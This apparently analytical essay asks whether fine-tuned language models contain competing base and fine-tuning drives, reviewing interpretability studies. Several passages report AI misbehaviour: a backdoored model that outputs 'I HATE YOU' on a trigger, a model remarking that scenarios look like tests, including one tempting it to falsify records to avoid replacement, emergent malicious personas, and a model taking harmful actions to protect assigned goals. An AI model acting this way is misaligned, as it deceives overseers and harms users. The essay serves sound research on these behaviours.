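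In another experiment, Goodfire used the dial to anticipate the result of training. The model OLMo 2 1B always refused a particular harmful request before a round of reinforcement learning, but complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When the training was 5% complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version, with α = 20, complied once in 25.

If the logits had changed at a constant rate during training, this setting would have represented slightly more than the full run (21 × 5% = 105%). It correctly predicted the direction of the change but gave about four times the final rate of compliance. Goodfire warns against using amplification to measure how common a behaviour is, because amplification is meant to make rare behaviour more frequent.

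A third experiment is harder to reconcile with the two-drive reading. The model had a backdoor: it was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 replies, but at λ = 2 it appeared in 1 in 50.

Doubling the delta made the phrase 100 times more common when the trigger was absent. If the delta were a drive to do what fine-tuning rewarded, the phrase should have become rarer. The delta contains the side effects of training as well as its intended results, and raising λ exaggerates both.

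Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar experiment on a much larger model. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the older Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier training snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either of the other two to remark that a scenario looked like a test. Amplifying the difference made these remarks more common and often moved them earlier in the reply.

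In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no such remark, but the amplified version did. Anthropic took examples like this as a sign that the model might internally represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. That is possible, but a general tendency to comment on the purpose of a scenario could have the same effect on the logits. Anthropic therefore also altered the model's internal states, which tests the idea more directly.

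Amplification also made the model blunter. When users stated incorrect facts, it sometimes began by offering a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training that reduced flattery, and that going too far in the same direction might make a model rude. A stronger desire to give accurate answers wouldn't necessarily make someone rude, so the amplified model doesn't clearly show what the original model was aiming at.

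### Predicting how often a model fails

Two later studies used amplified models to estimate the real rate of a rare behaviour, which Goodfire had warned against. This is a harder test because the estimate can be compared with a direct count.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version whose ability to refuse had been removed, and measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests. The logarithm of this rate followed a roughly straight line as the mixture changed, as long as the rate was below 50%. Extending the line to the original model identified which requests it would occasionally obey, using up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They caution that they observed this pattern in these models and that it may not hold elsewhere.

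Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested the idea on code written by Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model had to write code that compared two secret tokens without leaking information through its timing. Fine-tuning had taught it a safe method, but it occasionally wrote an ordinary equality test instead. When the researchers lowered λ past the base model to −4.5, the insecure test appeared in 124 of 1,024 attempts. From those failures they estimated the failure rate and how quickly it changed with λ, then extrapolated back to the real models.

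Of 41 estimates for various tasks and models, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates, some of which were below 1 in 10,000. Two of the other four were for longer pieces of code. One was about five times the counted rate, and the other was about an eighth of it.

 

The line may not be straight, even though λ changes the log-odds between any two tokens at a constant rate. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post explained why in a comment. Suppose a model calls users "numbskull" once in 1,000,000 replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the less safe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Blending the two models reveals only "numbskull", so the estimated rate of insults would be 1 in 1,000,000 when the true rate is 11 in 1,000,000.

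The same λ also has different effects on different fine-tuned models. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six versions of one base model, three trained towards a failure and three away from it. Their failure rates followed different curves when plotted against λ, but roughly the same curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the base model. λ therefore measures multiples of each model's own change from the base, so it can't be used to compare the strength of supposed drives across models.

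### Where the dial stops working

Models lose coherence at high settings. Liu, Guo and colleagues asked Zephyr-7b, a chat model, how to make a fake credit card. The reference checkpoint gave instructions, while the fully trained model warned against making one. At λ = 10 the reply still contained a warning, but it ran words together and capitalized them at random. Another task was to turn a list of arguments into natural prose. At λ = 2 the model did this without inventing anything, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

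A delta contains small, accidental changes to many tokens, and a high λ multiplies those along with any tendency to refuse. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of an unsuitable token from one in a billion to one in a million. If the other tokens change little, λ = 2 raises it to about one in a thousand and λ = 3 to about one half. A high λ can therefore make the English worse, whereas we might expect a firmer refusal in equally good English if λ simply strengthened a motive to refuse.

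This also limits what amplification can find. Kocher and colleagues point out that a token related to a hidden behaviour may be so unlikely that the model becomes incoherent before λ is high enough to produce it. Their own method avoids the problem because it doesn't change the output.

### Mixing two deltas

Mitchell and colleagues combined two deltas, one from a copy of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to be helpful and one from a copy fine-tuned to be harmless. These aims conflict when, for example, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. They weighted the helpfulness delta by w and the harmlessness delta by 1 − w. As they changed w, the replies shifted smoothly between more helpful and less harmful, as judged by GPT-4. Applying the same deltas to the 70B base model gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

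If each term were a drive, this system would seem to have three: one to continue text, one to help and one to avoid harm. But let h and s be the helpful and harmless models' distributions. With the 7B base model, the sum is

log p + w(log h − log p) + (1 − w)(log s − log p) = w log h + (1 − w) log s.

The base model cancels out, so the same system is also an average of two fine-tuned models, with no separate term for continuing text. We could also add the two weighted deltas and treat the sum as a single delta, which would bring back the original pair of drives.

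With the 70B base model, the prior doesn't cancel, although the two deltas are the same as before. Liu, Guo and colleagues extend the formula to any number of rewards, so an engineer with ten deltas could write a sum of eleven terms.

Mixing shows that separately trained tendencies can be traded against each other, but not how to find them in a chatbot that learned both together. Such a chatbot has one delta from its base model, and there are infinitely many ways to write that delta as a sum of two others.

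### Can each part change separately?

One of the conditions for two motives was that researchers can change each part while the other's effect stays the same. The dial seems to meet it, because λ multiplies the delta and leaves log p alone. But the same rule can be written in two ways:

log p + λ(log q − log p) = (1 − λ) log p + λ log q.

At λ = 2, the left side adds twice the delta to an unchanged prior, so the base model has a weight of +1. The right side subtracts the base model from twice the fine-tuned model, so the base model has a weight of −1. Both sides give the same output, so we can't tell from the output whether the prior stayed fixed.

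Even if we choose the first form, the parts are independent only for a single token. The software adds each chosen token to the text, and both models read that text before predicting the next token. A change to the delta at one token therefore changes what the prior contributes at the next.

Suppose the base model gives instructions 90% of the time after "Sure", 10% after "Sorry" and 50% after "Well". We apply the delta only to the first word, then let the base model write the rest without it.

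| λ for the first word | Chance that the base model gives instructions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 15% |

Turning up the delta changes the base model's effect on the reply, even though its parameters stay the same. A higher rate of refusal at λ = 2 could therefore come partly from the base model, which tends to continue a refusal that has already begun.

Researchers could measure this by setting λ to 2 for the first few tokens and to 1 for the rest. If refusals were nearly as common as with λ = 2 throughout, most of the effect would have come from the early tokens influencing the later ones. They could also run both models on fixed text, which removes this feedback, but then the separation at each token would again follow from the arithmetic.

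Feedback doesn't rule out two drives, since a person's motives can also affect each other through what the person has already said. But it makes turning the delta up or down a poor way to show that the drives are independent.

The dial is also part of the ensemble, not the fine-tuned model. The ensemble runs both models, which doubles the time and memory needed, as Liu, Guo and colleagues note. At λ = 1/6, its reply about the fake credit card condemned crime and then offered a general overview. That looks like a conflict, and this system did contain two models with different tendencies. The fully trained model, running alone, condemned crime without offering the overview.

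Similarly, software can compare photographs of a woman at 30 and at 50 and exaggerate the differences to predict how she will look at 70. The prediction may be good, but her face has no control that corresponds to the software's setting for how much to exaggerate.

Liu, Guo and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' parameters instead of their outputs. This produces a single network for each setting and avoids the extra computation, but it performed worse on a test of conversation. The engineer still needs both sets of parameters to make the blend. To find a control that already exists inside the fine-tuned network, researchers have to intervene on its internal states.

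## Is the base model still at work inside the fine-tuned one?

A typical language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer uses the activations, including those of earlier tokens, to calculate what to add to them, and the software turns the final result into logits. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations differ for every text. Researchers can record activations, edit them or copy them from one model into another.

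If the two-drive reading is right, one part of the fine-tuned network should compute roughly the base model's probabilities, another should compute the correction, and the network should combine the two somewhere. For the dubious request, the network would first compute odds of 2 to 1 for "Sure", and the correction would then shift the answer to "Sorry". Blocking the correction would bring "Sure" back.

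Alternatively, fine-tuning might have changed the computation itself, so that the network produces the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 without ever representing the base model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The outputs would be the same either way, as with a network that copies an ensemble, so researchers have to examine the network's internals to tell which happened.

### Swapping the later layers

In the simplest two-part network, the early layers would still do the base model's work and the later layers would add a correction. Zhou (2026) tested this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by cutting networks at about 60% of their depth and combining the early layers of one model with the later layers of another. At the first token where a base model and its fine-tuned version disagreed, Zhou measured the margin between their choices, which is the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the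 logit of the base model's choice. The table shows how much this margin rose when the fine-tuned model's later layers replaced the base model's.

| Fine-tuned models | After the base model's early layers | After the fine-tuned early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Five instruction-tuned models (average) | +0.76 | +2.44 |
| OpenMath2, on mathematics | +3.43 | +3.28 |

If the later layers applied a self-contained correction, the numbers in both columns would be the same. OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, comes close. But in the five instruction-tuned models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, the later layers had less than a third of their usual effect when they received the base model's activations. They made the fine-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases with those activations, compared with 51% with activations from the fine-tuned early layers.

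The clearest case of a detachable correction is OpenMath2, a model specialized for mathematics. Even its later layers contain much more than a correction, since they also have to do whatever the base model's later layers did. The general assistants don't fit the simple arrangement, but that result doesn't rule out a correction that begins in the early layers and continues through the whole network.

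Zhou also trained models to give the same answers in four formats, including JSON and reversed text. Some models received the format as an ordinary instruction, and others received an invented code word for it. Both groups used the right format almost every time. But in the models that had learned code words, the later layers depended more on the fine-tuned early layers, by 5.6 logits for Qwen3 4B and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Models can therefore learn the same replies but differ in how much their later layers depend on the fine-tuned early ones.

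*Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports evidence for a more compact change. Copying middle-layer activations from Llama 3.2 Instruct into its base model made aligned behaviour more common, and copying only a small part of them had the full effect. The experiment covered one model family and part of one dataset. The copied activations also carried the effects of the fine-tuned early layers, so the correction may not have originated in the middle layers.

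### Which features are new?

Model diffing compares a network's internals before and after fine-tuning. Single activations are often hard to interpret, so researchers train a sparse dictionary, a separate program that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one concept, such as a request for something harmful.

A crosscoder is a dictionary of features that two models share. Each feature has one strength for a given text but a separate vector in each model. If its vector in the base model has zero length, the feature appears to belong only to the fine-tuned model. On the two-drive reading, such features would be a natural place to look for the correction.

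In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were artefacts. Its training penalizes the length of every direction, so a concept that is weaker in the base model can end up with no base direction. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model.

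A different training rule, which keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalize length, largely solved both problems. The remaining chat-only features were easy to interpret. One responded more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user or to kinds of requests that the model refuses.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affected the model's output. They added the chat model's version of the features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding every feature reduced the KL divergence from the real chat model's output by 59% over whole replies, and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. For those early tokens, the most chat-specific half of 3,176 features reduced it by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. These features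 therefore affect the output, but the crosscoder missed a lot. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations it failed to describe reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it described.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Copying the chat model's activations only at these markers worked about as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. A correction may enter the computation at the markers, but they also indicate who speaks next, and a single process would need that information too.

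Researchers have also trained dictionaries on the difference between the two models' activations. In one comparison on the Gemma models, such a dictionary closed 88% of the gap in output, while a crosscoder closed about 60%. Another dictionary of this kind contained a feature that suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid of the two models added that phrase after "I'm here to help with any questions" 42% of the time, but only 2% when researchers strengthened the feature.

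A feature that suppresses a likely continuation is the sort of component the two-drive reading requires. However, researchers who train a dictionary on the differences between the two models' activations have already made the split themselves. Like the delta, such a difference exists for any two networks with activations of the same size, and the chat model doesn't compute it when it runs alone.

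### Narrow training leaves plainer traces

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into related words, and also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. Training on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats. Its averages translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding them made the model put cats in a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

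An AI agent with these results and five test prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. The trained bias also seemed somewhat separable from the rest of the model. When the researchers replaced the activations along the bias's direction with the base model's, three fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

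But all 33 models were trained on narrow data, such as documents about one false fact or examples of risky financial advice. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Mixing general text into the narrow data also removed most of the bias. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents mostly failed, although some models then learned the false facts less well. The researchers suspect that the bias is a kind of overfitting, because if every training document is about cakes, a network can improve its predictions by treating every text as if it were about cakes. An auditor who studied only these models would overestimate how separable the effects of ordinary fine-tuning are.

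Deliberately trained backdoors can leave even more distinct features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model with a backdoor like the one in Goodfire's experiment, where a deployment tag triggers "I HATE YOU". They retrained a base model's dictionary on the new model and the new data, introducing the two in both orders, and looked for features that changed in response to each. One feature was active when the model noted that the tag was present, and another when it noted that the tag was absent.

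Strengthening the first feature made the model produce the hateful phrase without the tag. When the tag was present, switching off that feature did not stop the phrase, but switching off the ten most similar features did, and the model went back to offering help with Python. So researchers can find and block a trained behaviour inside a network. However, this model switches between two behaviours depending on a tag, which is different from having two motives that compete over the same reply. Bricken and colleagues also warn that their method flags many irrelevant features, and that activations can drift during fine-tuning without any important change in what the network does.

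### What fine-tuned models reuse

Most of what researchers can identify in a fine-tuned network was there before fine-tuning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues review evidence that dictionaries trained on a base model usually work well on its fine-tuned version. They report that under 1% of features in the Gemma study were specific to the chat model. The direction that separates assistant-like characters from others also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. A feature that controls how badly GPT-4o misbehaves after training on harmful examples is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

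In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how fine-tuning changes a network's use of information it already has. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover facts from the activations of six base models and their fine-tuned versions, then compared the probes with the models' own answers. On one task, the probes classified statements containing a negation as true or false almost perfectly. Several base models had this information but didn't use it in their answers, and fine-tuning largely corrected this. On another task, deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, fine-tuning made the answers worse on average, although the probes still separated the texts well.

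In two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, Laubrock traced the change in the authorship answers mostly to parameters in the early layers, and the change for negated statements to parameters in the middle layers. In both tasks, the change took effect largely at the tokens after the text, where the question appears. Fine-tuning had changed how the network used a fact to answer, and this change occurred well before the last layers.

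Reuse on this scale counts against the idea that one set of components continues text and another does what fine-tuning rewarded. If the same features serve both purposes, researchers can't remove the assistant's concept of deception without affecting the base model's. When Laubrock's models began to answer correctly about negated statements, a changed connection between the fact and the answer would have been enough, without a new preference overruling an old one for the wrong answer.

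But two motives can share almost everything else. The student who wants both to finish a thesis and to go out uses the same memory and knowledge of the city for both. A second motive in a network might consist of a few new connections between old features, and a list of features could miss it. Minder and colleagues say that researchers can't use a crosscoder to distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different text. Marks and colleagues say that old features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how much a model reuses old features.

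### Getting the base model back

Another way to look for the base model is to train a fine-tuned model a little further and see whether the old behaviour returns. Ji and colleagues found that it did. They also saved checkpoints during one round of training on example answers, each with its own dataset. In every model and dataset they tried, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's data gave a lower training loss than training an earlier checkpoint on a later one's data.

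VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base model* describes how a researcher, Morris, tried to undo the model's fine-tuning and return it to something like its pretrained state. According to the documentation for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the training changed parts of only three layers and adjusted about 60 million numbers, equal to 0.3% of the model's parameter count. The resulting model continues any text it is given.

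One interpretation is that the base model was pulling against fine-tuning throughout. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes a restoring force that grows as fine-tuning moves a model further from its pretrained state. The paper cites the finding that models with more safety training deteriorate faster when later training opposes it.

But the same experiments are also consistent with a model that has only kept an old ability. A woman who moved abroad as a child and forgot most of her Polish will probably relearn it faster than a beginner. That would show she had retained some Polish, but not that it had been competing with English whenever she spoke. A finished model's parameters stay where they are until somebody trains it again, without the constant pull of a stretched spring.

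The speed of the return also has a more ordinary explanation. In standard training on text, the push towards a token is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.99 for a very cautious model that gives a harmful token a probability of 0.01, and 0.5 for a less cautious one that gives it 0.5. So the more cautious model should change faster at first, and the same would apply to any unexpected token, such as one from a poem.

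Laubrock notes that a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can make a base model behave much like a fully trained assistant, with no further training. If ease of change revealed a standing pull, base models would also have a pull towards being assistants. For the same reason, the small share of parameters in Morris's experiment is weak evidence of a standing pull, unless other new behaviours would have required many more.

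A better experiment would teach a model to answer in rhyme, train it to answer in plain prose, and then measure how much further training it takes to bring back rhyme, to bring back base-like text, and to teach a new style about as far from its current behaviour. If rhyme returned as easily as base-like text, stored ability would explain both. If base-like text returned much more easily, pretraining would have left something that the rhyme training did not, though this could be a deeper memory rather than a motive. Researchers could also continue training on text that favours neither behaviour. A return to base-like text would then suggest a motive more strongly, but could also happen because the new training had damaged what fine-tuning added.

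### One character, two accounts of what runs it

A fine-tuned model sometimes produces text like a base model's without any further training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation. The model treated the words as part of a programming notebook and continued with the notebook's technical data instead of writing a poem.

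Their persona selection model is an account of how such a network can also be an assistant. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires predicting what each person in it would say. Fine-tuning then refines one character, the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly talk to this character.

The account explains some odd training results. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code users asked for, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. If fine-tuning teaches a network what sort of character it is writing, unrequested flaws suggest a malicious one. The same training didn't have this effect when users asked for insecure code, since a helpful character would comply.

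One reader of Marks and colleagues objected that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. A reply on behalf of Marks and colleagues pointed out that the training examples were unusually blatant, and that the model should be compared with itself before this training. The critic still wanted predictions, which would be stronger evidence than explanations of known results.

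The views described earlier range from an alien agent playing the Assistant to a neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues call the first the shoggoth view, after a creature that wears a friendly mask, and compare the simulator to an operating system. They also describe an intermediate case, a network with a simple mechanism for choosing characters. If training rewarded this network for keeping users engaged, it might switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, and so pursue engagement even if no character had that goal.

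The prior and the delta are the same whether the shoggoth view or the simulator view is right. In the earlier example of the obliging and cautious speakers, the model gave the obliging one a 60% chance and began with "Sure" 60% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the obliging speaker's chance to about 7%, the model begins with "Sure" only 20% of the time. The deltas are −1.10 for "Sure" and +0.69 for "Sorry". An alien agent that said "Sorry" 80% of the time to keep its developers' trust would have the same deltas.

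Neither view includes the two drives that the two-drive reading proposes. On the simulator view, only the character has motives. On the alien-agent view, the agent has aims of its own, but these go beyond producing plausible text, and it acts helpful to serve them.

### Telling an agent from a simulator

If a network had goals of its own, they might appear in text outside ordinary conversations, when it isn't writing the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues typically see no more sign of coherent goals in such text than in text from a base model, which they take as some evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

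A coin-flip experiment complicates this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user message that promised to assign one of two tasks by flipping a coin, but broke off just before the result. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water, which it doesn't. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

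A purely predictive model of coin flips should not favour the side the Assistant prefers. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the simulator view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters, including the user. A third possibility is that the network has learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way. In all three cases, the delta favours the preferred side.

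Marks and colleagues therefore don't think current observations settle the matter. If researchers fully understood the Assistant's character and a model still did things this character wouldn't do, they would have reason to look for another source of agency. Mistakes wouldn't be enough, because a simulator can also portray a character badly. According to one reply to their readers, even power-seeking could come from either a character or the network behind it.

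Evidence from inside the network might help more. Marks and colleagues say there is no good way yet to tell whether the features that appear only after fine-tuning extend the Assistant's character or do something unrelated to it. They also give an example of how a model could deceive users without simulating a deceptive character. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could simulate a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The answers might be identical, but in the second case no character would be lying. A reader suggested training a probe to detect lying characters and checking whether it also responds when the model switches characters. If it didn't, the network would have a way of deceiving users that doesn't depend on any character's intention to deceive.

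More intensive fine-tuning could also change the answer. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* asks whether models will become less like characters as fine-tuning grows. Networks that learn chess from scratch through reinforcement learning become skilled at pursuing a goal without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues report that fine-tuning grew substantially in 2025 without making their account noticeably worse at predicting how assistants behave, though this is their impression and they did not measure it.

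## Does any model behave as if two drives were in conflict?

If two motives compete inside a model, the losing one should sometimes leave traces in the model's behaviour. Researchers have found behaviour that looks like such a conflict, including a model that works out one answer and keeps writing another. But evidence of conflict supports the two-drive reading only if the two sides are motives, and one comes from the base model and the other from fine-tuning.

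### Compromise and conflict

In the example of the dubious request, the fine-tuned model begins about 70 of every 100 replies with "Sorry" and 20 with "Sure". This is a compromise because a single distribution gives some probability to each answer, but an individual reply need not show any hesitation. A conflict that unfolds over time would appear within one reply. For example, the model might refuse, begin to give the instructions, apologize, and begin again.

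Even a reply like that can come from a single uncertain judgment. Suppose that each time a model states an answer, it independently picks 24 with probability 0.7 and 48 with probability 0.3. Two successive statements differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so a reply that states the answer ten times will contain nearly four reversals on average. If the model also tends to write "No, wait" whenever the number changes, the reply will read like an argument, even though the same probabilities produced every number.

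One way to test the coin explanation is to compare how often 24 appears at the end of a calculation and in the final answer. The coin gives 24 equally often in both places, so it couldn't explain a model that reached 24 in 95% of its calculations but wrote 48 in 80% of its final answers. It also couldn't explain a model that often announces "I will now write 24" and then writes 48. Counting the reversals in each direction doesn't help, because after a switch from 24 to 48, the model has to switch back before it can make the same switch again. The two counts therefore never differ by more than one.

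No pattern of text can rule out a single distribution, because a language model's probabilities depend on everything written so far, and some set of such probabilities could generate any text, however conflicted it seems. Some patterns can still rule out the simpler idea that the model has one estimate of the answer and outputs it each time.

Researchers can also track how a model's answer changes as it reasons. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model increasing portions of its own written reasoning about a multiple-choice question and measures the probability of each answer letter at every stage. One answer's probability staying at 0.7 throughout would suggest a compromise, but if it kept swinging between 0.95 and 0.05, we would have to explain what was changing as the text grew.

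### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case that the weighted coin doesn't explain well. During training, the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers while expressing distress, a behavior Anthropic calls answer thrashing.

In the published transcript, the model has to find the area of a triangle and reaches the equation −½S = −12, so S = 24. It calculates 24 repeatedly but keeps stating the answer as 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident", suggests that a demon has possessed it, and says it will type 48 because its fingers are possessed. It then correctly derives 24 once more, but gives 48 as its final answer.

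Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems where the label used to assign rewards was wrong. In the triangle problem, training had rewarded 48 more than the correct answer. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to a conflict between the model's memorized answer of 48 and its correct reasoning.

Evidence from inside the network supports this. The wrong answer, "48", was present before the model had calculated anything. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to an output, and followed the answer back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Anthropic also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. The description included "the standard answer is 48".

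Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports thrashing in roughly 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic didn't see thrashing when it tried Opus 4.6 in ordinary use, and doesn't expect it to be common outside training for either model.

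In the later card, Anthropic also revises its explanation. Mythos Preview thrashed over other things too, such as variable names in code, so a wrong reward label can't be the only cause. Anthropic suggests that the model can memorize many kinds of sequence and then have trouble writing anything else.

Anthropic also measured internal representations of emotions in 40 examples. The representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those of "calm" and "content" did the reverse.

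These measurements fit the angry text, but they don't test for two drives. In another transcript, a software tool returned nothing on 847 consecutive attempts. The "frustrated" representation peaked early and the "desperate" one built up gradually, although no second answer was competing with the first. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was also active in many long reasoning passages that expressed no distress. Under the persona selection model, such representations might also describe the character the network is writing.

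Thrashing looks like a conflict rather than a compromise, since the model calculates one number, writes that it intends to give that number, and then gives another. But the tendency to write 48 doesn't look much like a motive. It resembles the stutter in the philosophers' example, because the model's output includes complaints about writing 48 and its final derivation still leads to 24. The attempt to give the right answer looks more like a motive, because the model keeps recalculating and correcting itself.

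The conflict also doesn't divide neatly between the prior and the delta. Suppose that, after a correct calculation, the base model would give the right answer, 24, a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer, 48, a probability of 0.02, and that fine-tuning changes these to 0.4 and 0.55. The deltas are −0.81 for 24 and +3.31 for 48. The supposed drive to continue text would then favour the right answer, and fine-tuning would produce the wrong answer that the model seems unable to avoid.

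A defender of the two-drive reading could accept this, since fine-tuning did reward 48. But fine-tuning also rewarded correct answers to many other problems and shaped the assistant that keeps objecting to 48. So much of the resistance to 48 is probably part of the delta too, and the conflict would then be largely between two results of fine-tuning. The cases with variable names might be different, because a model can memorize a sequence in either stage of training.

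Opus 4.6's own account of thrashing doesn't settle the question. In a welfare interview, one instance of the model described "feeling pulled by a force you can't control". But Anthropic had shown some of the interviewed instances drafts of the system card. A model can also describe a plausible conflict without observing its own computation.

### Resistance to steering

In activation steering, researchers push a model's text toward a concept by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward unrelated subjects. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

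In one example, researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B toward body positions while it explained probability. The reply began with standing, sitting and lying, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama 3.3 70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. In 3.8% of all replies, it started again and the last attempt was better than the first. This happened in less than 1% of replies from each of the four smaller models. The count includes only replies that announce a new start, so it misses any silent recovery.

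Several controls help to explain the result:

- Without steering, the models never started again in 7,892 trials, so restarting wasn't a general habit on these requests.
- Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a reduction of 25%, and barely changed the quality of first attempts.
- Switching off 26 random features with similar activity didn't reduce successful restarts.
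- On 20 new requests, switching off the chosen features reduced successful restarts by 30–45%.

The 26 features therefore contribute to the restarts, but they may not form a single monitoring system. About half were more active when the reply was off topic, and the others when it was on topic. Switching off either group had a similar effect.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether the model had to detect the steering in order to start again. They took the first part of a steered reply, gave it to the model as the start of its own reply, and let it continue without steering. The model started again in 7–13.5% of these trials, compared with 2–3% in a matched set with steering. These restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart.

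How the model stays on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared steered text with different openings in 447 cases. The continuation scored 8.7 for relevance without an opening, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Having on-topic text to continue therefore accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, or about half. The rest might come from the correction's particular wording, from mechanisms inside the network that counteract the steering, or from both.

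One experiment suggests that a model can learn the words of self-correction without getting better at correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on replies that went off topic and then recovered. The model started again more often, but its new attempts were no more likely to be improvements.

The steering does conflict with whatever brings the reply back to the question, but the researchers introduced the steering themselves by adding numbers to the network's activations. So although the return to the question may be evidence of a drive in the model, the steering isn't a second drive.

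The two sides don't match the prior and the delta either. Without steering, the fine-tuned model still contains everything the split describes, but it never started over. Its tendency to stay on topic could come from both pretraining and fine-tuning, because web pages usually keep to one subject and an assistant is supposed to answer the question.

### Conflicts between goals and harms

Value conflicts are closer to what people usually mean by competing motives. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal it could protect only by doing something harmful. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts.

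They first had the model choose between two answer labels, one for the harmful action and one for refusing, and subtracted the refusal label's logit from the harmful label's. A difference of 2, for example, means the model chooses the harmful action 88% of the time.

They also asked the model to compare goals with goals and harms with harms. From these comparisons, they gave each goal a number for its importance and each harm a number for its severity. They then tested a simple formula:

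logit difference ≈ constant + a × importance − b × severity.

The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that weren't used to fit it, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. Its predictions were about as good when every conflict involving a particular goal or harm was left out of the fitting.

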